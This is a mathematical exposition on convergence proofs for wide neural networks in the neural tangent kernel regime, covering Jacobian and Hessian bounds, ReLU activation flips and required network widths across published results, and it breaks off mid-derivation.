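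### Which constant comes first

Lee and colleagues' lemma gives a constant K, independent of C, such that for every C the bounds hold with high probability on the ball of radius C/√m once the network is wide enough. The independence matters because the convergence proof uses K to choose C. The proof bounds the path length by 3KR₀/(λ√m), where R₀ bounds the initial error and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel, so it sets C = 3KR₀/λ. If K grew with C, then C would appear on both sides of this equation, which might have no solution.

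K does not depend on C because the ball shrinks as the network widens. On the ball of radius C/√m, the weight matrices have norm at most 2 + t/√m + C/√m. With t = √m/2, this is at most 3 whenever m ≥ 4C². A larger C requires a wider network (m ≥ 400 for C = 10, and m ≥ 4,000,000 for C = 1000) but does not change the bound of 3.

Only the bound on ‖J‖ has to be fixed before C. The Lipschitz constant enters the proof later, in the choice of width, so it can depend on C without circularity. At moderate widths it does, because one output weight in the ball can exceed its initial value by C/√m, and J then changes correspondingly faster as that neuron's incoming weights move. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues can state both bounds with a constant independent of C because a power of log m eventually exceeds any fixed C, but the width needed can be enormous when C is large.

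Liu and colleagues (2021) bound the second derivatives of the output with an explicit dependence on the radius. For a ball of radius R, in the parameterisation with standard normal initial weights, their bound is of order R^(3(D−1))/√m, up to logarithmic factors. Each of the D−1 hidden layers contributes a factor of R³, so doubling the radius multiplies the bound by 8 per hidden layer.

### Standard and NTK parameterisation

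As the network widens, the radius C/√m shrinks and the constant K√m, which bounds how fast J changes, grows. Both effects come from the choice of units for the weights. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) parameterisation uses weights of variance 1 and puts a factor 1/√m inside each layer. A step of length 1 in these weights corresponds to a step of length 1/√m in the standard ones.

Lemma A.1 of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues states the result in these units. For any failure probability there is a constant K such that, for every C, a sufficiently wide network satisfies

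‖J(θ)‖ ≤ K and ‖J(θ) − J(θ̃)‖ ≤ K(log m)ᶜ‖θ − θ̃‖/√m

for all θ and θ̃ within distance C of θ₀. The radius of the ball is now fixed, and L tends to zero. For n training inputs of length at most 1, K is √n times the constant for a single input.

The table compares the two versions, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Quantity | Standard | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the initial weights | 1/m | 1 |
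| Norm of J | √m | 1 |
| Smallest singular value α₀ | √(λm) | √λ |
| Lipschitz constant L | √m | 1/√m |
| Distance travelled | 1/√m | 1 |
| Step size | 1/m | 1 |
| Ratio q | 1/√m | 1/√m |

Both columns show why width helps: the initial error stays of order 1, and q falls like 1/√m in either parameterisation.

Lee and colleagues also give an NTK version of their lemma, but as printed it lacks the factor 1/√m that Lemma A.1 includes. Without that factor, the lemma bounds the change in J across the ball only by order 1, which is too weak to support their theorem that the kernel changes by order 1/√m.

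The conversion divides the first layer by √d, where d is the input dimension, and the later layers by √m, but leaves the biases unscaled. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that a standard network trains exactly like its NTK counterpart does with step size η₀ if it uses η₀/d for the first weight matrix, η₀/m for the later ones and η₀ for the biases. Lee and colleagues use η₀/m for all parameters. The contributions of the first layer and the biases to the kernel then tend to zero, so these parameters do not take part in training in the limit of infinite width. The convergence theorem still holds, but λ is then the smallest eigenvalue of a different kernel.

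### Controlling the Hessian

One can also bound the derivative of J instead of comparing J at two points. For one training example, J is the gradient of the network's output, and its Lipschitz constant on a ball is the largest norm on that ball of the output's Hessian H (not the Hessian of the loss). For n examples, stacking the n gradients gives L ≤ √n · ε, where ε bounds the norm of each of the n Hessians on the ball.

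Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, start with a two-layer network

f = (1/√m) Σₖ vₖσ(wₖ · x),

where the output weights vₖ are fixed at +1 or −1 and only the wₖ change. Each neuron has its own weights, so a mixed second derivative for two different neurons is zero. The Hessian consists of one block per neuron, (1/√m)vₖσ″(wₖ · x)xxᵀ, and its norm is that of the largest block. For tanh, |σ″| is at most 0.77, so with inputs of length 1

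‖H‖ ≤ 0.77/√m

at every weight vector. This bound needs neither a ball nor a probability.

With 100 examples, L is at most 7.7/√m, so about 23,700 neurons are enough to guarantee the bound L ≤ 0.05 used in the numerical example. If the targets are ±1 and the initial output is zero, the initial error is 10. With α₀ = 0.5, the condition q ≤ 1/4 then requires L ≤ 0.00625, and about 1.5 million neurons are enough to guarantee this.

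The squared length of the gradient is (1/m) Σₖ σ′(wₖ · x)², an average of m terms, so it stays of order 1 while the Hessian shrinks. The gradient's length combines small contributions from all neurons, whereas the norm of the Hessian is the largest contribution from any single neuron. Suppose the weights move a distance R, shared equally among the neurons, so that each moves R/√m. To first order, each neuron can change the output by about R/m, and the m changes add up to R. The second-order changes are of size R²/m^(3/2) each and add up to only R²/√m.

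The same contrast appears in every hidden layer of a deeper network. The gradient depends on the Euclidean length of the vector of derivatives with respect to the layer's activations, while the Hessian depends on the vector's largest entry. If the vector has m entries of similar size, its largest entry is about √m times smaller than its length. The argument fails if the output passes through a nonlinear function or if one layer is narrow, because the Hessian then need not shrink.

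Liu and colleagues (2020) use this to show that the kernel stays nearly constant because the Hessian is small, not because the weights barely move, as is commonly said. Each individual weight moves only by order 1/√m, but the second-order term depends on the Euclidean distance, which is of order 1 at every width because every solution is at least ‖r₀‖/β away from the initial weights. They also separate this effect from output scaling. Both make Chizat and colleagues' criterion κ small, but output scaling shrinks the initial error relative to the scale of the model, whereas widening the network shrinks ‖H‖/‖J‖² and leaves the error unchanged.

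A small Hessian on the ball yields a lower bound on the kernel. Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper assumes that K(θ₀) has smallest eigenvalue α₀² and that, on the ball of radius R,

ε ≤ (α₀² − μ)/(2β√n R)

for some μ below α₀², where β bounds ‖J‖. It concludes that the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least μ throughout the ball. The proof has three steps.

1. For example i, let Jᵢ be its row of the Jacobian and Hᵢ its Hessian. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, Jᵢ(θ) − Jᵢ(θ₀) is the integral of Hᵢ(θ₀ + τ(θ − θ₀))(θ − θ₀) over τ from 0 to 1. The segment lies in the ball, so the row changes by at most εR.
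2. Stacking n rows gives ‖J(θ) − J(θ₀)‖ ≤ √n εR, which is at most (α₀² − μ)/(2β).
3. The kernel changes by J(θ)(J(θ) − J(θ₀))ᵀ + (J(θ) − J(θ₀))J(θ₀)ᵀ. Each of the two terms has norm at most β times the change in J, so together they are at most α₀² − μ. By Weyl's inequality, the smallest eigenvalue stays at least μ.

Applying Weyl's inequality to K in step 3 gives a weaker bound than applying it to J after step 2. In the numerical example, where √n ε = 0.05, the inequality bounds the change in K by 2 · 3.1 · 0.1 = 0.62. This exceeds the initial smallest eigenvalue, 0.25, so it does not guarantee that the eigenvalue stays positive. Applying the inequality to J guarantees an eigenvalue of at least 0.16. To get the same guarantee through K, L would have to be about 6.7 times smaller, and since L scales as 1/√m, the network would have to be about 45 times as wide. The bound through K is weaker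 because it depends on β, the largest singular value of J, although only the smallest needs to be controlled.

A nearly constant kernel is also more than convergence requires. Liu and colleagues show in the 2020 paper that the kernel is exactly constant only if the model is linear in its weights.

### Irregular networks and the number of weights

In deeper networks, the proof relies more on the random weights to keep the Hessian small. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* (Zhu, Liu and Belkin, 2022) extends the bound to networks whose connections form any directed graph without cycles. Neurons in such a network may have very different numbers of incoming connections, and m is the smallest such number beyond the first layer.

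A neuron with k incoming connections receives the input (1/√k) Σᵤ wᵤfᵤ. The Hessian of this input contains the sum (1/√k) Σᵤ wᵤHᵤ, where Hᵤ is the Hessian of the incoming neuron u. At θ₀ the wᵤ are independent standard normal variables, so the norm of this sum has a tail bound like that of a single normal variable. It exceeds t with probability at most 2p · exp(−t²/(2v)), where p is the number of weights and v is the norm of (1/k) Σᵤ Hᵤ². For any k, v is at most the largest ‖Hᵤ‖², so the norm of the sum is likely to be at most about √(2 log p) times the largest ‖Hᵤ‖. The bounds in earlier proofs grew with the largest number of connections, so those proofs needed neurons with similar numbers of connections.

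The factor √(log p) comes from covering all directions in weight space. If p is a power of m, this factor is only of order √(log m). If p were exponential in m, it would be of order √m and would cancel the factor of 1/√m. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that no neuron has more incoming connections than a power of m, although they believe the result holds without this assumption.

The tail bound applies at θ₀, where the wᵤ are independent of the matrices Hᵤ. At other points, the proof must again add a correction that grows with the distance from θ₀. The final theorem bounds the Hessian by order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, at every point of a ball of fixed radius, with probability at least 1 − exp(−a(log m)²) for some a > 0.

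### Covering the ball with a finite net

A more direct approach is the grid method mentioned earlier for random projections. It adds up the failure probabilities over finitely many points (a union bound), then uses a Lipschitz constant to extend the bound to the rest of the ball. The points form a net if every point of the ball lies within a distance s of one of them. In p dimensions, a net for a ball of radius R needs at least (R/s)ᵖ points.

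A union bound over the net fails for the tangent kernel. The two-layer tanh network with d inputs has p = md. As in the ReLU case, each kernel entry contains an average of m numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, at any fixed weights this average differs from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2mt²). Even a coarse net with s = R/2 has at least 2^(md) points. With t = 1, the largest deviation that makes sense, the union bound is therefore at least 2exp(m(0.69d − 2)), which exceeds 1 for every d ≥ 3 and grows with m. Widening the network makes each failure less likely, but it also adds dimensions to the ball, so the number of net points grows exponentially in m and cancels the gain.

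A net does work for the norm of a random weight matrix W. The norm is the maximum of uᵀWv over unit vectors u and v, and for fixed u and v this is a normal variable with variance 1/m. The probability that |uᵀWv| exceeds 3 is at most 2exp(−4.5m). Nets with s = ¼ need at most 9ᵐ points on each of the two spheres, so there are at most 81ᵐ ≈ exp(4.39m) pairs, and the sum of the failure probabilities tends to zero as m grows. Extending the bound from the nets to all unit vectors doubles it, so ‖W‖ ≤ 6 with high probability, compared with the true value of about 2. Unlike an average of numbers between 0 and 1, uᵀWv has no upper limit, so one can raise t until the failure probability for each pair shrinks faster than the number of pairs grows.

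The union bound fails for the kernel because it adds up the failure probabilities at neighbouring points as if the failures were unrelated, even though the Jacobian hardly differs between those points. The perturbation argument uses this similarity. It amounts to a net with the single point θ₀, which suffices whenever LR is smaller than α₀.

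## What replaces smoothness for ReLU networks?

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the Jacobian J of a ReLU network can jump when the input to a neuron changes sign. Take again the two-layer network f = (1/√m) Σₖ vₖσ(wₖ · x), with output weights fixed at ±1, σ now ReLU, and training inputs x of length 1. The derivative of f with respect to wₖ is vₖx/√m if wₖ · x ≥ 0, and zero otherwise. When wₖ crosses the hyperplane wₖ · x = 0, a row of J changes by a vector of length 1/√m, no matter how short the step is. The change per unit of distance is therefore unbounded, so J is not Lipschitz on any ball that such a hyperplane cuts.

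A ball around θ₀ would be too small to be useful if it had to avoid every hyperplane where a neuron switches on or off for a training example. With m neurons and n examples there are mn of these hyperplanes, and for standard normal weights the nearest one is typically about 1.25/(mn) from θ₀. With 10,000 neurons and 100 examples, that distance is about a millionth, while training moves the weights by a distance of order 1.

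But each jump is small, so J changes a lot only if many neurons change sign. Proofs for ReLU networks therefore bound the number of sign changes instead of L.

### Which neurons can flip

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) studies this two-layer network with standard normal initial weights wₖ, training only the first layer. Suppose no wₖ moves further than R from its initial value. Then wₖ · x changes by at most R, because x has length 1. So a neuron can flip on x, meaning wₖ · x changes sign, only if |wₖ · x| ≤ R at the start.

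At θ₀, wₖ · x is a standard normal variable. Its density is at most 1/√(2π), and the interval from −R to R has length 2R, so

P(neuron k can flip on x) ≤ 2R/√(2π) ≈ 0.8R.

For R = 0.01 this is 0.8%, so about 80 out of 10,000 neurons can flip on a given input. The other 9,920 or so keep the same derivative as long as the weights stay within these limits.

The initial weights alone determine which neurons can flip within the region. A single random event at θ₀ therefore covers every weight vector in the region, as it does for the weight-matrix norms in smooth networks, so the proof needs no ε-net.

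### From flips to the kernel

Entry (i, j) of the tangent kernel K depends on the weights only through the share of neurons active on both inputs, so it changes only when neurons flip on input i or input j. Its expected largest change is at most 4R/√(2π), so the expected sum of the largest changes over all n² entries is at most 4n²R/√(2π). By Markov's inequality, this sum is at most 4n²R/(√(2π)δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The norm of a matrix is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so the same bound holds for the norm of the change in K.

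Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel in the limit of infinite width. For a sufficiently wide network, the smallest eigenvalue of K(θ₀) is at least ¾λ with high probability. The change in K costs at most another λ/4 if

R = √(2π)δλ/(16n²) ≈ 0.16δλ/n².

The smallest eigenvalue then stays above λ/2 throughout the region.

The argument needs λ > 0, which Du and colleagues prove when no two inputs are parallel. Their proof uses the same jumps in the derivative that make the network non-smooth. As a function of w, the derivative for input i jumps on the hyperplane perpendicular to that input. Inputs that are not parallel have different hyperplanes, so no linear combination of the other derivatives can cancel the jump. The derivatives are therefore linearly independent, which makes the limiting kernel positive definite.

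### How far one neuron moves

The speed of wₖ under gradient flow is at most Σᵢ|rᵢ|/√m, and hence at most √n‖r‖/√m. While the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least λ/2, the error falls at least as fast as e^(−λt/2). Integrating the speed over time shows that no neuron moves further than

2√n‖r₀‖/(λ√m).

Du and colleagues' Lemma 3.3 omits the factor 2, which affects only the constant in the required width. The bound on how far the weights move shrinks as the width m grows, while R does not depend on m. For large enough m, the weights therefore move less than R, and the first-exit argument completes the proof. This requires a width of order n⁶/(λ⁴δ³).

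With n = 100, λ = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and an initial error of 10, the radius is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the movement falls below it only with more than 10²⁰ neurons. Part of this width requirement comes from crude counting. For a single input, whether each of the m neurons can flip is independent of the others, so in a wide network the number that can flip is very unlikely to exceed twice its mean. The norm of an n × n matrix is also at most n times its largest entry in absolute value. With these two bounds, a radius of about λ/(13n) suffices. In the example, this radius is 500 times larger and reduces the required width to under 10¹⁵.

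Neither number describes real networks. Du and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 1,000 random points with random labels. Wider networks converged faster, a smaller fraction of their neurons changed sign, and the largest distance any neuron moved was smaller. These trends match the theory's predictions about width, but they don't confirm its constants.

For steps of finite size, Du and colleagues separate the neurons that cannot flip on input i from those that can. If a neuron cannot flip, its contribution to output i changes exactly linearly with the step. For the others, the proof uses only the fact that ReLU never changes by more than its argument does. Because there are few of them, this bounds their part of the change by a small multiple of the error. With a step size η of order λ/n², each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ/2.

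The proof also extends to training both layers. Training the output weights adds a second matrix to the kernel, and since this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, it cannot lower the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Satpathi and Srikant, 2021) includes biases by appending a 1 to every input, and shows that gradient flow ends within a distance of order m^(−1/4) of the solution that the network's linear approximation at θ₀ would reach.

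### One ball per neuron or one for all weights

Du and colleagues bound each neuron's movement separately. A single ball for the whole weight vector would let a few neurons account for all the movement, which produces more activation flips.

Suppose the whole weight vector may move a Euclidean distance T. If the movement is spread evenly, each neuron moves T/√m, and at most about 0.8T√m neurons flip on a given input. The worst case is to move only the neurons that are easiest to flip. The j-th smallest value of |wₖ · x| is about 1.25j/m, so flipping the N easiest neurons takes a squared distance of about 0.52N³/m². Setting this equal to T² gives

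N ≈ 1.24(Tm)^(2/3).

For a million neurons and T = 1, that is 12,400 flips instead of 800.

Gradient descent cannot concentrate its movement like this, because all output weights have the same size and every neuron has the same bound on its speed. Using a separate ball for each neuron preserves this constraint, which is lost with a single ball for the whole weight vector.

The table shows how the change shrinks with the width m in a two-layer network when T and the data stay fixed.

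| Network and movement | Share of neurons that flip | Change in J | Change in K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth activation | none to count | m^(−1/2) | m^(−1/2) |
| ReLU, movement spread evenly | m^(−1/2) | m^(−1/4) | m^(−1/2) |
| ReLU, worst case over the whole ball | m^(−1/3) | m^(−1/6) | m^(−1/3) |

Each entry of K is an average over neurons, so it changes in proportion to the share of neurons that flip. Each flip changes one block of a row of J by a vector of norm 1/√m, so the norm of the row's total change is the square root of that share.

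Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, state the worst case as a bound on the Jacobian. Their Lemma 7 takes initial weights of standard deviation ν and says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector within Euclidean distance R of θ₀ satisfies

‖J − J(θ₀)‖² ≤ 2nR^(2/3) / (ν^(2/3) δ^(2/3) m^(1/3)).

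The proof uses the same counting argument in reverse. If more than 2N neurons flipped on some input, at least N of them would have started at least as far from their hyperplanes as the N-th closest neuron, and moving them all across would take a distance greater than R. The printed proof bounds the failure probability for one input at a time, so covering all n inputs requires replacing δ with δ/n or using a sharper tail bound than Markov's inequality.

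Zhang and colleagues use the lemma for natural gradient descent, which replaces the gradient Jᵀr by Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r so that all components of the error shrink at about the same rate. Their general theorem requires J to differ from J(θ₀) by less than α₀/6 on the ball of radius 3‖r₀‖/α₀. This condition allows J to have jumps, so the theorem needs no Lipschitz constant. Lemma 7 establishes the condition for wide ReLU networks.

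A ball around the whole weight vector also has the advantage that it can be smaller. Together, Du and colleagues' limits for the m neurons allow a total distance of 2√n‖r₀‖/λ, which is 2,000 in the example, while the path-length bound ‖r₀‖/α allows only about 45. The smaller distance makes up for the worse exponent of m, and with careful counting both approaches need a width of order n⁴/λ⁴ when the initial error is of order √n.

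### Deep networks

In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's input changes because its own weights move and because the activations it receives change. The change in the activations depends on the weights of the earlier layers and, during training, on the neuron's own initial weights. Limiting how far each neuron's weights move therefore no longer gives a simple limit on the change in its input, so proofs use the total change across a layer instead.

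*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Lei and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) carries out this count for a network with D hidden layers, standard normal initial weights and a factor √(2/m) in each layer. Each layer's weight matrix may move by at most R in norm. The initial matrices have norm about 2√m, so ω = R/√m measures the movement relative to the initial weights.

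Their Lemma 15 works upwards through the layers. Suppose that the activations of the layer below have changed by at most order D²ω, ignoring logarithms. The inputs to the next layer's m neurons then change by a vector of length at most order D²R. The proof picks a threshold κ and splits the neurons that flip into two groups:

- Neurons whose initial input was smaller than κ in absolute value. There are at most order mκ of them, by the same density argument as for two layers.
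- Neurons whose initial input was larger than κ. Each must have changed its input by more than κ, so there are at most order D⁴R²/κ² of them.

The sum is smallest when the two counts are about equal, which gives a flipped share of order D^(4/3)ω^(2/3). The exponent 2/3 on ω is the same as in the two-layer worst case.

The back-propagated signal, and with it the gradient, changes by the square root of this share, which is of order ω^(1/3) times a power of the depth and logarithms. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) use a gradient-stability lemma of the same order (Lemma F.6) in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. They first show that the kernel of a deep ReLU network at θ₀ is close to its infinite-width limit, then use the lemma to show that it stays close during training. This leads to their theorem that a sufficiently wide trained network makes nearly the same predictions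 as kernel regression with the limiting kernel.

Because the error is of order ω^(1/3), moving the weights a thousand times less shrinks the bound on the change in the gradient only tenfold, whereas a Lipschitz bound would shrink a thousandfold. The ω^(1/3) bound also compares each point only with the random initial weights θ₀. For two other points in the ball, it gives twice the error, however close together they are.

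### Semi-smoothness

Because the error does not vanish for short steps, the descent lemma needs a new term. Suppose that J has norm at most β on the ball and that the Jacobians at any two points of the ball differ by at most ε. Let d be a step inside the ball and J̄ the Jacobian averaged along it. The outputs change by J̄d, which remains true for ReLU because the outputs are continuous and have a derivative at almost every point of the segment. Expanding the square loss gives

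ℒ(θ + d) = ℒ(θ) + ⟨r, J̄d⟩ + ½‖J̄d‖²,

and replacing J̄ by J in the middle term costs at most ε‖r‖‖d‖. Therefore

ℒ(θ + d) ≤ ℒ(θ) + ⟨∇ℒ(θ), d⟩ + ε‖r‖‖d‖ + ½β²‖d‖².

The term ⟨∇ℒ(θ), d⟩ is the first-order change in the loss. The last term is the usual curvature penalty, which is negligible for short steps. The term ε‖r‖‖d‖ comes from the jumps. In a smooth network ε would be at most ½L‖d‖, so this term would also be quadratic in the step, and the inequality would reduce to the descent lemma with S = β² + L‖r‖. For ReLU the term is linear in the step, like the first-order change, so shortening the step does not shrink it relative to that change.

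What helps is a gradient that is large compared with the error. With d = −ηJᵀr and ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ α‖r‖, the inequality becomes

ℒ(θ + d) ≤ ℒ(θ) − η(1 − ε/α − ½β²η)‖∇ℒ(θ)‖².

The loss falls for a small enough step size η whenever ε < α. For example, with α = 1, β = 10 and ε = ½, any η below 0.01 works. The same reasoning improves Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's version for discontinuous Jacobians. They require ε ≤ α²/(2β), but their induction still works with ε ≤ α/2, a limit β/α times as large.

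Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2019) introduced this inequality for deep networks in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* and called it semi-smoothness. For initial weights of variance 2/m and a fixed output dimension, it reads, up to constant factors in the last two terms,

ℒ(θ + d) ≤ ℒ(θ) + ⟨∇ℒ(θ), d⟩ + D²ω^(1/3)√(m log m) · √(nℒ(θ)) · ‖d‖ + D²nm‖d‖².

Here ‖d‖ is the largest norm of any layer's change, and ω is the radius of the ball in the same norm. The factor √ℒ(θ) corresponds to ‖r‖, D²ω^(1/3)√(nm log m) to ε, and D²nm to β². The factors of m appear because J has norm of order √m in this parameterisation. As in the two-layer case, the inequality is useful only with a lower bound on the gradient, which Allen-Zhu, Li and Song prove separately.

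Li and colleagues prove a corresponding bound for the outputs. For any two weight vectors in their ball, the output at one differs from its linear approximation around the other by at most order D^(8/3)R^(4/3)/m^(1/6), up to logarithmic factors. Apart from the depth factor, this is the distance R times the change in the gradient, which is (R/√m)^(1/3).

### How the constants grow with depth

The layer-by-layer bounds for smooth networks allow each layer to multiply a vector's length by up to 3, and the same method applied to ReLU networks gives constants that are exponential in the depth. One layer has norm about √(2/m) · 2√m ≈ 2.8, so the bound for 20 layers is about 2.8²⁰ ≈ 10⁹.

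Li and colleagues reduce this to a constant of order D², up to logarithms, or 400 for 20 layers. Their Lemma 16 shows that, with high probability, all weights in the ball satisfy

|f(θ, x) − f(θ₀, x)| ≤ C D²√(log m) · R for every input x of length 1.

This Lipschitz constant is with respect to the weights, not the input x, and the distance between two sets of weights is the largest norm of the change in any layer. It corresponds to β, not L, because it bounds changes in the outputs rather than in the Jacobian.

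The exponential bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a vector points in the most stretched direction of every layer. When a vector is chosen independently of a layer's weights, ReLU switches off about half of the neurons, but the factor 2 under the square root in the layer's scaling makes up for this, so the vector's length stays the same on average. Li and colleagues extend this to all vectors with at most about m/(D² log m) nonzero entries. A net covering these vectors is small enough for a union bound, which shows that each layer changes their length by a factor of at most 1 + C/D. The product of these factors over D layers stays below a constant.

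Any unit vector is a sum of about D² log m such sparse pieces, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the product of all layers has norm at most of order D√(log m). The bound still holds after the weights move, as long as at most about m/(D² log m) neurons flip in each layer. The change in the output is a sum of D terms of order D, one for each layer whose weights move, so it is of order D².

To cover every input on the unit sphere, the proof uses a net of points about 1/(Cᴰ√m) apart. The spacing must be this small because the only available bound on the network's sensitivity to x is of order Cᴰ. The number of points is therefore exponential in D, but the required width depends only on its logarithm, which adds a single factor of D. The width must still be of order D¹¹ times the input dimension times R², up to logarithms. Li and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial constant also holds far from the initial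 weights.

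## How wide must a network be, and for which architectures is this proved?

The required width follows from comparing two distances. In the NTK parameterisation, the ball needs a radius of 2‖r₀‖/α₀ at every width m, while the distance α₀/(2L) over which the Jacobian bounds survive grows like √m. The network is wide enough once α₀/(2L) reaches 2‖r₀‖/α₀, which is the condition q ≤ 1/4 again. With L = C/√m it becomes

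m ≥ (4C‖r₀‖/α₀²)².

### An explicit width in numbers

For smooth activations, the convergence theorem of Lee and colleagues requires

m ≥ (18K³R₀/λ²)²,

where R₀ bounds the initial error, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel JJᵀ/m, and K√m bounds both the norm of J and its rate of change on the ball. Suppose there are 100 training examples with targets ±1, the initial outputs are close to zero, and K = 3 and λ = 0.25. Then R₀ is about 10.

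In units of 1/√m, the path has length at most 3KR₀/λ = 360. The kernel changes by at most 2K²/√m = 18/√m per unit of path, so by at most 6,480/√m in total. The proof allows a change of λ/3 = 1/12, which requires √m ≥ 77,760, or about six billion neurons in each hidden layer. The initial error must also be below R₀, the Jacobian bounds must hold on the ball, and the kernel at θ₀ must be close to its limit, but Lee and colleagues give no explicit widths for these three conditions.

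With the same constants, the condition q ≤ 1/4 for gradient flow requires only 230,400 neurons, about 26,000 times fewer than the proof by Lee and colleagues. Their proof bounds the path by a multiple of β‖r₀‖/α² instead of ‖r₀‖/α, which increases the required √m by a factor of β/α = K/√λ = 6. It also applies Weyl's inequality to the kernel instead of to J, which increases √m by another factor of 6. Together, these two steps multiply the required width by 6⁴ ≈ 1,300. Looser numerical constants account for the remaining factor of about 20.

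The same two steps also introduce powers of n into the required width. If K and R₀ are both of order √n, which is possible, the explicit condition requires a width of order n⁴/λ⁴, and q ≤ 1/4 requires a width of order n²/λ².

### Where the other powers of n come from

The proofs need a wider network for ReLU than for a smooth activation, because ReLU's sign changes make the bound on the change in J shrink more slowly as the width grows. Keeping that change below about α₀/2 on a ball of radius √(n/λ) takes a width of order n²/λ² for smooth activations, compared with the n⁴/λ⁴ found earlier for ReLU with careful counting.

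The spread of the training inputs can save a power. Take the two-layer tanh network with fixed output weights ±1/√m and inputs of length 1, and let X be the n × d matrix of inputs. For a unit vector u, the part of (J − J̃)ᵀu that belongs to neuron k is Xᵀ applied to a vector of length at most 0.77‖wₖ − w̃ₖ‖/√m. Summing the squares over all neurons gives

L ≤ 0.77‖X‖/√m.

The worst case is ‖X‖ = √n, when all inputs point the same way. For 100 random inputs in 100 dimensions, ‖X‖ is about 2 instead of 10, so the required width for this network falls from the 1.5 million neurons computed earlier to about 61,000. If n ≥ d and the inputs are well spread, ‖X‖² is of order n/d. The condition q ≤ 1/4 then requires the number of weights md, rather than the width m, to be of order n²/λ².

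In a later paper, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi obtained the same power of n for ReLU networks. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the square root of the number of parameters must exceed the number of training examples. Song and colleagues point out that this result applies only when the first layer alone is trained, and that its probability of success does not approach one even as the width goes to infinity.

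Training the output weights as well can reduce the required width to linear in n. Suppose the network is f = Σₖ vₖ tanh(wₖ · x), without the factor 1/√m, and every vₖ starts at 0. At θ₀ the kernel contains only products of activations, summed over m neurons, so its smallest eigenvalue is about mλ₁, where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of one neuron's expected contribution. The Hessian for one example has one block per neuron, of norm at most 1 + 0.77|vₖ|, so L is of order √n at any width. With targets ±1, q is then of order n/(mλ₁). About 16n/λ₁ neurons are enough for the ball argument, and a further factor of log n ensures that the kernel at θ₀ is close to its mean.

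The smaller width is possible because the output is √m times larger than in the NTK parameterisation, so the network trains lazily and behaves much like regression on fixed random features. Song and colleagues criticise earlier linear-width results for either starting from weights that lead to lazy training or training only one layer. Their own theorem covers training both layers of a two-layer smooth network with order n^(3/2) parameters, up to logarithms. They attribute the improvement to a suitable random scale for each layer, which they say can avoid lazy training. With √n input features, n^(3/2) parameters correspond to a width of order n.

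Eftekhari, Song and Cevher (2019), in *Nearly Minimal Over-Parametrization of Shallow Neural Networks*, had already claimed that a number of weights linear in n is enough for a weighted form of gradient descent. They assume at least order n hidden neurons, so the network has at least order nd weights, which is linear in n only if the input dimension d stays fixed.

### Stated requirements compared

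For deep ReLU networks of depth D, Song and colleagues cite width requirements of n²⁴D¹² from Allen-Zhu, Li and Song and n⁸D¹² from Zou and Gu. They also report that Nguyen and Mondelli obtained a subquadratic requirement on the number of parameters for deep networks whose layers narrow towards the output, with an initialisation that leads to lazy training.

Some recent results need much smaller widths. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) shows that a width of order λ⁻² is sufficient for gradient descent with a constant step size, the same power of λ that q ≤ 1/4 gives. Tsipory and colleagues add noise to the training of deep smooth networks and need a width of order (n/λ₁)², up to logarithms, but they guarantee only that the expected loss falls to a small positive level.

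Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, prove that 4 log(n/ε) neurons are enough for training to succeed with probability 1 − ε. For n = 100 examples and ε = 0.01, that is 37 neurons. The inputs must be nearly orthogonal, which is likely for random inputs when their dimension is at least of order n². Each output weight must also start at least as large in absolute value as the norm of its neuron's input weights, so that it never changes sign. The width is logarithmic because each example needs an active neuron whose output weight has the sign of the target, and a random neuron meets both conditions with probability ¼. The proof follows the path of training and does not use a ball around the initial weights.

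| Result | Network and layers trained | Size required, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | two layers, ReLU, first layer trained | width n⁶/λ⁴ |
| Allen-Zhu, Li and Song | D layers, ReLU | n²⁴D¹² |
| Zou and Gu | D layers, ReLU | n⁸D¹² |
| Lee and colleagues | D layers, smooth, all trained | width n⁴/λ⁴ (with K of order √n) |
| Liu and colleagues | D layers, smooth, all trained | width nR^(6D−4)/λ² for a ball of radius R |
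| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | two layers, ReLU, first layer trained | n² parameters |
| Song and colleagues | two layers, smooth, both trained | n^(3/2) parameters |
| *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* | wide networks in the lazy regime | width λ⁻² |
| Tsipory and colleagues | D layers, smooth, all trained, with noise | width (n/λ₁)² |
| Dana and colleagues | two layers, ReLU, both trained, nearly orthogonal inputs | width log n |

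The rows are not directly comparable because different papers define λ for different kernels, and some count neurons while others count parameters. Song and colleagues list all their figures as numbers of parameters, but Du and colleagues' n⁶ is a width, and a network of that width has n⁶d weights.

The width that Liu and colleagues require grows fastest with depth, because their bound on the Hessian gains a factor of R³ with every hidden layer. For D = 3 layers and a ball of radius R = 10, the factor R^(6D−4) in the required width is 10¹⁴ alone.

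### Networks whose Hessian does not shrink

The ball arguments above rely on a linear output layer and on wide hidden layers. If the output instead passes through an activation, so that f = σ(g) for a wide network g with linear output, then

H_f = σ″(g)∇g∇gᵀ + σ′(g)H_g.

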